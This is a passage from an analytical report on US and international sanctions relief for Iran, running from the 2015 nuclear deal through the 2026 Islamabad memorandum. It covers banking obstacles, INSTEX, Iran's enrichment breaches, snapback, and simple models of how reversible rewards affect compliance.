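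*Annex II*, published by the EEAS, lists the sanctions the deal covered. A footnote limits American relief to "non-U.S. persons", meaning foreigners and foreign companies that no American owned or controlled. Americans still needed permission for almost any business with Iran, but the United States agreed to license sales of passenger aircraft, imports of Iranian carpets and foods such as pistachios and caviar, and business by American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

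### The layers of American sanctions

The law firm Gibson Dunn reviewed each of the American measures in *The U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). The measures differ mainly in who can remove them and for how long.

| Layer | How a president can relieve it | Treatment in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential orders, resting on a national emergency | Revoke them at any time | Some revoked; those behind the embargo kept |
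| Penalties on foreign banks that pay for Iranian oil (2011 statute) | Waive for up to 120 days at a time | Waived |
| Penalties for dealing with Iran's energy, shipping and metals industries (2013 statute) | Waive for up to 180 days at a time | Waived |
| Penalties for large investments in Iranian oil (1996 statute) | Waive for up to a year at a time | Waived |
| Terrorism list, which brings export controls | Certify that Iran has stopped supporting terrorism, and give Congress 45 days' notice | Kept |
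| Human rights penalties (2010 statute) | No waiver; certify, among other things, that Iran has freed all political prisoners | Kept |

Much of Iran's relief came through waivers that expired every few months unless the president renewed them. Congress could have blocked the waivers in 2015 under a law that required it to review the deal, but opponents could not get a resolution of disapproval through the Senate. The sanctions statutes would stay in force unless Congress repealed them, so opponents did not have to act to keep them.

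The embargo that barred Americans from trading with Iran stayed mainly for political reasons. It dated from the 1990s, and Washington justified it by Iran's support for terrorism as well as its weapons programmes. American negotiators offered relief only from "nuclear-related" sanctions. Few American measures concerned the nuclear programme alone, so negotiators had to decide which counted as nuclear, and they left the embargo out. The law did not require them to do so. Presidential orders created most of the embargo, and although Congress wrote part of it into statute in 2010, the president may exempt exports he considers in the national interest.

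The choice also reduced American support for the deal. The Quincy Institute's *The Economic Dimensions of a Better Iran Deal* argues that too few groups in Washington or Tehran would defend a new agreement that gave American companies no stake in trade with Iran. Boeing, which sold aircraft to Iran under a licence, was one of the few large American companies with business in Iran to lose in 2018.

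### Where a sale stops

In a hypothetical 2016 deal, a German company agrees to sell a €2 million packaging line to an Iranian food producer. Real exporters met each of the obstacles described below.

After sanctions were lifted in 2016, European law allowed a German company to sell a machine to an Iranian buyer, and the United States had waived its penalties for foreigners who made such deals. The company still had to check the machine and the buyer. If American parts made up more than a tenth of the machine's value, the sale needed an American licence. If someone still on the American blacklist owned the buyer, the company risked the same American penalties as before. Iran's Revolutionary Guards remained on that list and had interests in much of the economy, often through other companies.

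Exporters next needed insurance against buyers failing to pay. The deal had ended the penalties for insuring trade with Iran, and state export-credit agencies in Germany, France, Italy and Denmark were setting up schemes to support exporters. According to Batmanghelidj, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *Using ‘technical guarantees’ to restore and sustain the Iran nuclear deal*, the schemes ran into trouble even before the American withdrawal because banks would not join them. The embargo also still barred American reinsurers from sharing private insurers' risk.

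Most sales that failed did so because the payment could not go through. Iran earned much of its foreign currency from oil, which traders price in dollars. Dollar payments normally pass through an American bank, and the embargo barred American banks from handling them for Iranian trade. A July 2016 column in The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, called banking and finance the deal's biggest hurdle and noted that nobody could say how Iran would finance the aircraft purchases it had announced.

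Paying in euros avoided the dollar ban, but banks still feared breaking it by accident. Small banks with no American business might accept the payment, but they rely on larger ones to pass it on. RUSI's *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* describes this problem in Britain, where a few clearing banks, most with extensive business in the United States, handle everyone else's transactions.

A bank that charged 1 percent to handle a €2 million payment would earn €20,000. A one in 100,000 chance of a €5 billion penalty would cost it €50,000 on average, so it would refuse even if the payment seemed almost certainly legal. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay even more, nearly $9 billion, for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Laws passed after the 2008 financial crisis had also made some bank staff personally liable for compliance failures.

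American officials tried to reassure the banks, and in 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met bank compliance officers in London and encouraged them to do business with Iran. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, who had previously run the US Treasury's campaign to keep banks out of Iran, publicly refused. He pointed out that Washington had not withdrawn its warnings about financial crime there. Washington also gave no assurance of how regulators and prosecutors would later treat the business. *Iran in the Era of Financial War*, an essay published by the Government of Canada, calls the American outreach ineffective, partly because the officials recommending trade with Iran had been warning against it months earlier.

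Even if the German company found a willing bank, it would expect to supply spare parts and collect instalments for years, while the waivers had to be renewed every few months. Contracts signed before a UN snapback would be exempt from it only if they also complied with the old resolutions. In a January 2018 survey of executives whose multinationals were active in Iran, 79 percent said their company had delayed plans to enter the market in the previous two years. The survey may understate companies' caution, since it left out those that had decided against Iran altogether. The essay attributes most of the delay to sanctions, though it acknowledges that Iran was a difficult place to do business in any case.

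### What Iran gained

Sanctions had hurt Iran badly before the deal. A witness told the U.S. House of Representatives (2015) that they had halved Iran's oil exports and kept it from bringing home its earnings from the oil it still sold. Rounded official estimates show a strong recovery.

| | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports, barrels a day | A little over 1 million | More than 2 million |
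| Economic growth | Slightly below zero | About 4 percent, after about 12 percent in 2016 |
| Trade with the EU | About €8 billion | About €21 billion |
| Foreign direct investment received | About $2 billion | About $5 billion |

Most of the growth in 2016 came from oil. Iran had idle wells and former customers, and a cargo takes weeks to deliver, so neither side had to trust that relief would last. A factory or gas field pays back its cost over ten years or more, so investors were far slower to commit. In July 2017 the French company Total signed a contract to develop part of the South Pars gas field, a project worth nearly $5 billion. By the time the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal ten months later, Total had spent less than €40 million on the project.

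Aircraft deliveries also fell short of the announced orders. Iran Air ordered 100 aircraft from Airbus, 80 from Boeing and 20 from ATR, a European maker of small propeller planes. It received three from Airbus, none from Boeing and 13 from ATR.

Iran also regained access to its money abroad. The US Treasury estimated that Iran had more than $100 billion in foreign accounts but could use only a little over $50 billion, because it owed or had committed the rest. Critics of the deal often counted the whole sum as a reward.

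Households also gained somewhat. Responsible Statecraft (2021) reports that real wages were 11.6 percent higher in the first quarter of 2016 than a year earlier and rose another 8 percent over the following year, about a fifth in all. Sanctions relief can explain only part of the first increase, because it had barely begun by then.

### Whether Iran got what it was promised

In July 2016 The Soufan Center's *One Year Since the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2016) argued that the countries that had imposed sanctions did what the deal required and Iran then asked for more, though it acknowledged that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Some of the disappointment had causes other than sanctions. When relief began, CNAS's *Despite Sanctions Relief, Iran's Prospects Look Bleak* (2016) predicted that low oil prices and a weak economy would limit the gains. Nephew (2016), who had been the lead American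 sanctions negotiator, concluded after six months that domestic problems had stalled relief as much as fear of the remaining sanctions had.

The opposing view is that legal permission to trade was only part of the reward if banks were unwilling to handle the business. International Crisis Group's *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022) concludes that Iran never received sufficient and lasting economic benefits. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Foreign commercial banks* goes further and calls the relief "nominal", which is hard to reconcile with the oil figures. Responsible Statecraft accepts that living standards improved but says that by the end of 2017 Iran was clearly not heading for the normal economic relations envisaged in the deal.

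The deal's text supports both sides. Its preface promises "steps on access in areas of trade, technology, finance, and energy", and paragraph 33 commits the parties to agree on steps to ensure that access. But the promise not to obstruct trade, in paragraph 29, covers only policies "specifically intended" to harm Iran's economic relations. Batmanghelidj and colleagues argue that governments also break this promise when they fail to help willing companies, because the effect on Iran is the same. That stretches the wording, since a bank's refusal is not a government policy. Their complaint is stronger under paragraph 33, although that paragraph doesn't specify the steps or when the parties should take them.

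In December 2016 most Iranians told pollsters that the United States had lifted the sanctions it had agreed to lift but was finding other ways to keep their effects. By January 2018 most believed that it had not lifted all of them. The formal relief had not changed in between, so disappointment with the results probably led more Iranians to doubt that the United States had kept its promise.

In the compliance inequality, a sender that keeps its word removes all the harm that sanctions do, but Iran's experience suggests that it removes less. In the earlier example, a government that valued its programme at 6 would give it up for relief worth 8 if it was confident enough of getting that relief. If caution among banks and insurers means that lifting sanctions removes only 60 percent of the harm, the relief is worth at most 4.8, and the government would refuse even if it trusted the sender completely.

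In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Miller recommends that sanctioning governments make relief more effective by offering export credits, clarifying what business is permitted and, sometimes, lifting non-nuclear sanctions as well. The European schemes suggest that credits alone are not enough, because a bank still has to handle the money.

### The same obstacles in June 2026

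The interim memorandum of 17 June 2026 promised much more than the 2015 deal. Washington would end "all types of sanctions", including the ban on Americans trading with Iran, on a schedule still to be negotiated. IANS's *US Eases Iran Oil Sanctions Amid Talks* (2026) reported that the Treasury's 60-day oil licence, which ran until 21 August, permitted dollar payments, unlike the relief of 2016. To do so, it had to override prohibitions under a dozen legal authorities.

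Few new buyers came. The day after the licence appeared, China was still Iran's only major customer, according to *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low* (Gnana, 2026). *Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a week later that other buyers were staying away because they feared the consequences. Their caution was reasonable. Washington revoked the licence after two weeks and gave traders ten days to wind down existing deals, according to Sputnik's *US Revokes Iran Oil License* (2026). A buyer that had relied on the August date would have been caught with oil on order. However, two weeks during a shaky ceasefire is a poor test of what a longer licence might have achieved.

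The United States had also added sanctions since 2016. In September 2019 the Trump administration blacklisted Iran's central bank for financing terrorism, and later did the same to its national oil and tanker companies. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Tiptoes Through Sanctions Minefield Toward Iran Nuclear Deal* cites sanctions lawyers who say that foreign firms will avoid Iranian oil until these companies get relief. In 2024 Congress added penalties for ports, ships and refineries that handle Iranian oil. A president can waive these penalties for up to 180 days at a time, but can end them only by certifying that Iran no longer supports terrorism and has dismantled its ballistic missiles as well as any nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An agreement limited to enrichment could not meet those conditions.

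Other governments controlled the rest of the relief. The United States could not end the UN sanctions restored in 2025 without a new Security Council resolution, which France or Britain could veto. The EU had added to its own sanctions during 2026 and named the Revolutionary Guards a terrorist organisation. Gibson Dunn estimates that about $100 billion of Iran's reserves sit in restricted accounts outside the United States, where foreign banks decide whether to release the money. The smaller sum held in the United States is open to claims by victims of terrorism who have won judgments against Iran, and a president cannot cancel their rights. Shalal and Gardner (2026), in *Undoing the 'tangled nest' of Iran sanctions won't be easy or quick*, judged that lifting the sanctions could take years. The memorandum gave negotiators 60 days to agree on a schedule.

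## Withdrawn relief and Iran's response, 2018 to 2026

The relief that banks and investors had distrusted lasted less than two and a half years. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal and restoring its sanctions. Governments have taken relief away from Iran twice more, first through the UN in September 2025 and then in July 2026, when the United States cancelled an oil licence.

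### The American withdrawal and a year of compliance

Trump based his decision on objections to the deal's terms, not on a breach of its limits. In the speech, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *Exiting the Deal Part 1*, he argued that "even if Iran fully complies" it could soon be close to a bomb. A White House fact sheet added that the deal had enriched Iran's government and enabled its "malign behavior". Iran therefore could not have kept its relief by complying more carefully.

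The United States reimposed sanctions in August and November 2018. Iran's oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day in 2017 to a few hundred thousand by late 2019.

Iran nevertheless stayed within the limits for another year. In May 2019 the IAEA measured its stock of enriched uranium at 174 kilograms. The deal capped the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride gas, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium. American sanctions now applied whatever Iran did, so its remaining reasons to comply were the hope of trade with Europe and the wish to avoid the return of UN sanctions.

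### Europe's attempt to keep trade going

The EU forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but most large ones worried more about losing American business than about EU penalties. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain founded INSTEX, a company meant to let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money to or from the country.

Suppose a French importer owes an Iranian pistachio grower €1 million, and an Iranian hospital owes an Italian company €1 million for medicine. Through INSTEX, the French importer would pay the Italian company, and a partner company in Iran would arrange for the hospital to pay the grower. Both debts would be settled without a bank transfer between Europe and Iran.

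INSTEX could work only if Europe bought roughly as much from Iran as it sold. Iran's main export to Europe was oil, and European purchases ended in May 2019, when the United States cancelled a set of sanctions waivers, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*. INSTEX completed its first sale, about €500,000 of blood-treatment medicine, in March 2020. Iran's trade with the EU in 2017 was worth about 40,000 times as much. INSTEX never completed another sale, and its ten shareholder governments decided to close it in 2023.

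In a joint statement published by the UK government, Britain, France and Germany said that European exporters had wanted to use INSTEX and that Iran had blocked it for political reasons. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman replied, according to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune, that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into it. Iran's obstruction may explain why there was no second sale of medicine, but not why INSTEX never handled oil, the trade whose loss hurt Iran most.

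### Iran's breaches from 2019

President Hassan Rouhani announced the first breach on 8 May 2019, exactly a year after the American withdrawal. He gave the remaining parties 60 days to restore Iran's oil sales and banking links, and threatened a further step if they failed. Iran took another step about every 60 days until January 2020 and said it would reverse them all if relief returned.

| Date | Iran's step | What had just happened |
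|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Stops observing the caps on enriched uranium and heavy water | Washington ends its last waivers for buyers of Iranian oil |
| July 2019 | Exceeds the uranium cap; enriches to about 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 | The 60 days run out |
| September 2019 | Drops limits on centrifuge research | Another 60 days run out |
| November 2019 | Resumes enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain | Another 60 days run out |
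| January 2020 | Drops limits on the number of centrifuges | The United States kills the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent | Attackers kill Iran's leading nuclear scientist; parliament orders more enrichment |
| February 2021 | Stops applying the additional protocol | Parliament's deadline for sanctions relief passes |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent | An explosion damages the Natanz plant; Iran blames Israel |
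| June 2022 | Removes 27 IAEA cameras | The IAEA's board censures Iran |

The IAEA's quarterly reports show how the stock grew. The figures are kilograms of uranium.

| Date | All enriched uranium | Enriched to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 174 | 0 |
| November 2019 | 372 | 0 |
| February 2021 | 2,968 | 0 |
| February 2022 | 3,197 | 33 |
| August 2023 | 3,796 | 122 |
| February 2024 | 5,526 | 122 |
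| October 2024 | 6,604 | 182 |
| May 2025 | 9,248 | 409 |
| June 2025 | 9,875 | 441 |

Iran's steps in 2019 were small and easy to undo, because it could have shipped out or diluted a few hundred kilograms of reactor-grade uranium within weeks. Its steps in 2021 were more serious. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, compared with about a year when the United States left the deal.

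President Biden's administration opened indirect talks with Iran in April 2021 on restoring the deal. The talks came close to an agreement in August 2022 but failed. Iran wanted an end to an IAEA inquiry into old traces of uranium and a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden could not give.

### Lost relief, or a plan to advance anyway

Critics of the withdrawal say Iran broke the deal because it had lost what it was promised. *Snapback Sanctions*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, says Iran stopped complying with a deal that the United States had already "wholesale violated". The Trump administration argued in 2018 that Iran had never meant to stay peaceful. *U.S. Withdraws From Iran Deal*, a VOA editorial giving the American government's view, cites Iranian documents that Israel had published shortly before, which Trump said proved that Iran had pursued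 nuclear weapons.

The documents are good evidence that Iran had lied about its past, but much weaker evidence of its plans in 2018. In *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* (2026), Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association writes that American intelligence and the IAEA both concluded that Iran had ended its organised weapons programme in 2003. She adds that American intelligence still judged in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb. In March 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, said that the agency saw no sign of a "structured" weapons programme.

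The timing favours the lost-relief explanation for 2019. Iran waited a year after the American withdrawal, announced each step in advance and began within days of losing its last legal oil customers. The deal's main limits on enrichment would also have expired around 2031, so a government that wanted a large programme could have waited and built one lawfully. But a government that intended to expand anyway would have welcomed the withdrawal as an excuse.

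The loss of sanctions relief is a weaker explanation for what Iran did after 2021. By then Washington was offering to restore most of the relief, yet Iran was accumulating uranium enriched to 60 percent, a level for which it had no evident civilian need. Assassination and sabotage had hardened its position, and a more hostile president, Ebrahim Raisi, took office in August 2021. Diplomacy did limit the stock of 60 percent uranium at times. The stock was no larger in February 2024 than in August 2023, and between those dates American detainees were exchanged for access to frozen money. In November 2024 Iran offered to stop adding to the stock, but the IAEA's board censured Iran days later, and the stock more than doubled within seven months.

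Iran accumulated enriched uranium but stopped short of building a weapon. A government might do this to gain leverage in negotiations or to be able to build a bomb quickly. Iran never enriched to 90 percent, although that was technically a short step. Its restraint could have come from either fear of attack or peaceful intentions.

### The UN sanctions return in September 2025

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, allowed any country in the deal to notify the Security Council that it believed another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Unless the Council passed a resolution continuing the relief within 30 days, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia or China can normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under this procedure, known as snapback, the Council had to vote to keep the relief, so a single Western veto could end it.

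The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members objected that it no longer had the right, and the attempt had no effect. France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice of snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure was due to expire.

By then Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA, after Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the Europeans offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, met its inspection obligations and dealt with their concerns about its highly enriched uranium. Iran let inspectors back into Bushehr, its undamaged power station. On 9 September Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi and Grossi agreed in Cairo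 on procedures for wider inspections, but the Europeans objected that the agreement set no dates for visits to the bombed sites.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the relief. It needed nine votes but got only four, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, so no Western government had to veto it (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The sanctions research firm Kharon reported that the Council also rejected a late Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay. The old resolutions, including their ban on enrichment, returned on 28 September, and the EU restored many of its own sanctions the next day.

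Russia and China do not accept that the resolutions are back in force. They argue that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had themselves broken the deal by keeping sanctions that were due to end in October 2023. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov accused Western governments of undermining the Council's authority, and Russia said it would not enforce the sanctions, according to Middle East Eye. The Europeans answer that they invoked the dispute procedure in January 2020. The resolution's text supports them, since it requires only that the notifying country believe there has been a serious breach. The Russian and Chinese argument depends more on fairness, because Iran had complied for a year after the United States stopped.

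The restored UN sanctions had limited economic effect because Iran was already under American sanctions. An expert quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said the restored measures mainly concerned security, including an arms embargo and permission to inspect Iranian cargo. China already bought about 90 percent of Iran's oil exports. The Soufan Center's *UN Sanctions on Iran Are Reimposed* (2025) predicted that Russia and China would mostly ignore the sanctions.

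Iran responded by suspending the Cairo agreement. Its enrichment plants were in ruins, so it could not easily retaliate by enriching more uranium, but it could still deny inspectors access. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would not leave the NPT, although a member of parliament had threatened in August that it would.

### The Islamabad Memorandum

In indirect nuclear talks in February 2026, the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, offered Iran free reactor fuel for life if it gave up enrichment, and Iran refused. Davenport thinks the refusal was predictable. Iran claims a right to enrich, and it had reason to doubt an American promise after the 2018 withdrawal and the 2025 bombing, which took place during negotiations. Fuel from the United States would also require a cooperation agreement, which Congress could block.

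Iran offered to pause enrichment for several years and then enrich to as much as 20 percent for research reactors, without accumulating enriched gas. It also offered to dilute its uranium enriched to 60 percent. Davenport considers the offer too weak as it stood but thinks it was probably not Iran's final position. On 28 February, two days after the last round of talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports.

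Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire on 8 April and the memorandum that followed. On 17 June, Trump signed the memorandum at Versailles and Pezeshkian signed it in Tehran, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Some accounts date the memorandum to 14 June, when Pakistan announced the agreement, or to 18 June. The terms below come from the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

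| Subject | Immediately or during the talks | Later or in a final deal |
|---|---|---|
| War | Both sides stop fighting; the United States ends its blockade within 30 days | American forces leave Iran's vicinity |
| Strait of Hormuz | Iran makes its "best efforts" to give ships safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Iran and Oman agree on how to run the strait |
| Oil | American waivers for exports, banking, insurance and transport | Waivers continue until sanctions end |
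| Frozen funds | The two sides agree on how to release them | Iran's central bank decides who receives the money |
| Sanctions | No new American sanctions | End of all American and UN sanctions, on an agreed schedule |
| Reconstruction | Work on a plan with regional partners | At least $300 billion |
| Nuclear programme | Iran keeps its programme as it is | Iran at least dilutes its stockpile, under IAEA supervision; the two sides settle enrichment |

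Under paragraph 13 of the memorandum, negotiations on a final deal would begin only once the ceasefire, the lifting of the blockade, safe passage, the oil waivers and the release of funds were under way, and all of these had to continue. Iran's main immediate concession in return for the oil waivers was therefore reopening the strait, while it only had to leave its nuclear program as it was.

Nobody could verify Iran's compliance, because the text did not provide for inspections before a final deal. Davenport reports that Vice President JD Vance expected talks on inspections within days of the first meeting in Switzerland. Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed sites and that a final agreement would settle the matter.

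It is also unclear when Iran was to get its frozen money. An American official read one version of the text aloud to reporters, and Axios' *READ* published it with a warning about punctuation. In that version, the United States would make the funds available "upon the implementation of the MOU". Iran Watch's text puts a full stop before those words, so implementation starts only the discussion of procedures. Neither version gives an amount or a date.

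### The oil licence and its revocation

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, announced the oil licence on 22 June. The licence is dated 21 June and expires on 21 August, according to OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026), a few days after the 60 days for negotiations were due to run out. Iran could sell oil openly for the first time since 2018. ABC News' *What to know about Treasury Department's temporary license for Iranian oil sales* (2026) reported that experts expected Iran to get better prices, since buyers could no longer demand a discount for the risk of breaking American sanctions.

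The United States and Iran held a second round of talks in Doha on 30 June and 1 July, even though fighting had resumed after Washington blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships. On 7 July projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The Treasury then cancelled the licence for Iranian oil sales, though not in response to a nuclear breach. The cancellation came hours after the British military reported the tanker strikes, according to AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026). Schuler's *U.S. Revokes Iran Oil Waiver After Hormuz Attacks, Launches New Military Strikes* (2026) also links the decision to the attacks on shipping.

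Washington could argue that Iran had broken its promise of safe passage, which was part of the same memorandum. Iran could answer that the United States had promised to keep the waivers until sanctions ended and not to attack. The memorandum included a plan for a body to monitor compliance but no procedure for withdrawing the waivers.

The revocation also affected sales already agreed to. OFAC's *General License X1* (2026) required any payment to a blacklisted person or company during the ten-day wind-down to go into a frozen account in the United States. Iran's blacklisted national oil company could therefore deliver a cargo in that time but could not use the money.

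### The position in early December 2026

The negotiating period ended on 17 August without a deal. In September the United States and Iran discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz and lifting the US blockade in phases, but each wanted concessions before easing its own pressure, according to Reuters' *US, Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz and end US blockade* (2026). An American official told The Jerusalem Post that there would be no deal unless it covered nuclear issues (*Donald Trump willing to bend on Iran sanctions*).

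By December Iran was offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States met its demands. These included unfreezing Iranian assets, lifting oil sanctions and ending the blockade and the war, according to Geo News' *Iran says US sanctions won't raise diplomatic leverage* (2026). The offer included no nuclear concessions. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) quoted Araghchi as saying that Iran did not trust the United States but would negotiate if it saw sincerity. On 7 December, however, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that the head of Iran's nuclear agency had said the supreme leader had not authorised talks.

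American pressure has increased. In November the Treasury blacklisted more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, alleged front companies and individuals. The rial has fallen to a record low of three million to the dollar. Araghchi called the sanctions harmful but said Iran had to bear them to remain sovereign.

Inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting and have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The highly enriched uranium remains unaccounted for. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, rules out inspections of attacked or threatened sites until the agency condemns the strikes, and says Iranian experts will rebuild the damaged installations (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

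## How reversible a reward should be

The governments that granted Iran the relief it lost in 2018, 2025 and 2026 had kept an easy way to take it back. They had a reason to, since a target that can lose its reward has a motive to keep complying. But the target may also doubt the reward, because the sender could withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the target's conduct.

### A yearly payment that may stop

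Suppose a sender offers a reward worth 1 a year, starting now, for as long as the target complies. The target values each year's payment at 0.9 of the one before because it cares less about later benefits. If the payments never stopped, the reward would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 to the target.

Let q be the chance each year that the sender stops paying for good even though the target has complied. Next year's payment is then worth 0.9(1 − q), each later one shrinks by the same factor, and the whole series adds up to:

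1/(1 − 0.9(1 − q))

The payments are worth 10 to the target if q, the yearly chance that they end, is 0, about 5.3 if q is 0.1, and about 3.1 if q is 0.25. If the sender asks for a permanent concession that costs the target 5, such as shipping warheads abroad, the target accepts when q is 0 or 0.1 and refuses when it is 0.25. The target refuses once q exceeds one in nine, or about 11 percent a year, and a democracy can easily exceed that limit. If a country elects a president every four years, and each election has a two in five chance of choosing someone who will end the payments, q is about 12 percent.

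The answer changes if the target can undo its concession at no cost, for example by restarting idle centrifuges. A permanent cost of 5 is equivalent to 0.5 a year forever, so the target gains 0.5 in every year that the sender pays. It therefore accepts at any q, but it undoes the concession when the payments end, which happens after four years on average at q = 0.25.

A target in that position might also take the money while secretly running centrifuges. It would then gain 1 a year instead of 0.5, until inspectors caught it and the sender stopped paying. If losing the reward is the only punishment, a reliable sender needs inspectors with an 11 percent chance of catching the cheating each year to deter it. At q = 0.25, the inspectors need a chance of almost 50 percent, because a target that expects to lose the reward anyway risks less by cheating. The sender keeps the reward reversible to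 deter cheating, but its own unreliability weakens that deterrent.

| Yearly chance that the sender stops (q) | Value of the reward | Permanent concession costing 5 | Average years of restraint if the target can undo the concession | Yearly chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Accepts | No end | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | Accepts | 10 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | Refuses | 4 | 48% |

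### Instalments, lump sums and escrow

Negotiators can shift the risk from one side to the other in several ways. Instalments keep it small for both, as when Ukraine exchanged warheads for reactor fuel. The 2026 plan for Iran had looser terms. According to Axios' *What's in the Iran deal Trump says he's ready to sign* (2026), relief would grow beyond the first oil waivers if Iran complied and showed "good faith" in the talks. Washington alone would judge good faith, which can't be counted the way warheads can, so Iran bore most of the risk that further relief would not come.

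Matching steps tie the size of one side's move to the size of the other's. Axios' *U.S. and Iran reach deal but need Trump's final approval, officials say* (2026) describes a draft in which the United States would lift its blockade of Iranian ports in proportion to the recovery of commercial shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Both governments can track ships, so neither has to rely on the other's word, and each risks only what it has conceded so far. But any attack on shipping, whoever orders it, halts both sides' steps. The News International's *Text of interim US-Iran agreement sent to Congress* (2026) reports a 30-day deadline in the final text, which puts more of the risk on the United States because it arrives whether or not the ships have returned.

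When a reward is front-loaded, the sender delivers most of it before the target has done much, and so bears most of the risk. Iran's oil licence of June 2026 was front-loaded. Davenport reports that members of both American parties called the memorandum a win for Iran because the relief came early and the nuclear commitments were vague. But Iran could keep only what it earned before the Treasury revoked the licence, which was two weeks' sales.

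A true lump sum can succeed where a yearly reward fails. A target that puts q at 0.25 values the yearly reward at only 3.1, so it refuses to make the permanent concession, which would cost it 5. It would accept 6 in cash, and the sender would save money, since honoring the yearly reward would cost 10. But the same 6 would buy little from a target that could restart its centrifuges the next day. Lump sums are therefore better suited to acts that the target cannot undo, while ongoing restraint is better rewarded with continuing payments.

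Escrow, in which a third party holds the reward until the target has performed, protects both sides if the holder is independent. No arrangement with Iran has fully achieved this. In June 2026 Iran said that Washington had agreed to release $12 billion in frozen Iranian money. The National's *Iran says agreement reached with US to release $12 billion* (2026) reported that Washington had not confirmed the agreement and that American officials suggested Iran would have to spend the money on American goods. In 2023 Qatar held $6 billion for Iran and froze it again under American pressure, so in practice Iran bore the risk.

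In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *США и Иран подготовили мирное соглашение со взаимными уступками* (2026), citing sources close to the Qatari and Pakistani mediators, described an interim deal that would exchange Iranian nuclear concessions for the release of frozen funds. A week later, Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026) relayed a report that the mediators' plan would cap enrichment at 3.67 percent, the limit in the 2015 deal. On those terms, if the United States released the money all at once, Iran could keep it and later drop the limit. The two sides had not announced a deal by early December.

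### Rules for taking a reward back

Snapback puts nearly all the risk on the target, because a single government can start it. But a government that has left the deal may lose this power. When Washington tried to use it in 2020, the Dominican Republic was the only other Security Council member to support the attempt, according to *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020).

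Using snapback also makes the next offer of relief harder to deliver. Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) pointed out that the economic relief Iran wanted in June depended on a deeply divided Security Council. The Europeans had also already used snapback, so they could no longer threaten it.

Snapback at least had written rules on who could invoke it, on what grounds and how long the process would take. The 2026 memorandum had none for the oil waivers. After the Treasury cancelled the licence, an American official told AFP that the memorandum was "entirely performance-based" and that Iran would benefit only if it showed "good behaviour" (Gulf Times, *US revokes Iran oil waiver*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry called the cancellation a "clear violation" of Article 10 (ANI, *Iran Condemns US Revocation of Oil Sanctions Waiver*, 2026). With written grounds for cancellation,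 Iran and potential buyers of its oil would have known what could end the sales, though the quarrel over the tankers would still have happened.

Legislative approval makes a reward harder to reverse, because the sender gives up some of its freedom to change course. In his CNAS commentary, Miller thinks requiring the Senate to approve every nonproliferation deal as a treaty would set too high a bar in a polarised country. He suggests letting Congress pass a resolution of disapproval instead, as it already can with civil nuclear cooperation agreements. A deal would survive this review more easily, but the review commits Congress to little, because the deal stands without anyone having voted for it. The 2015 deal survived this kind of review, but Iran still bore the risk that the United States would change course, and the next president left the deal within three years.

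A treaty would have made leaving harder but not impossible. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001 and left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019.

### Outsiders with something to lose

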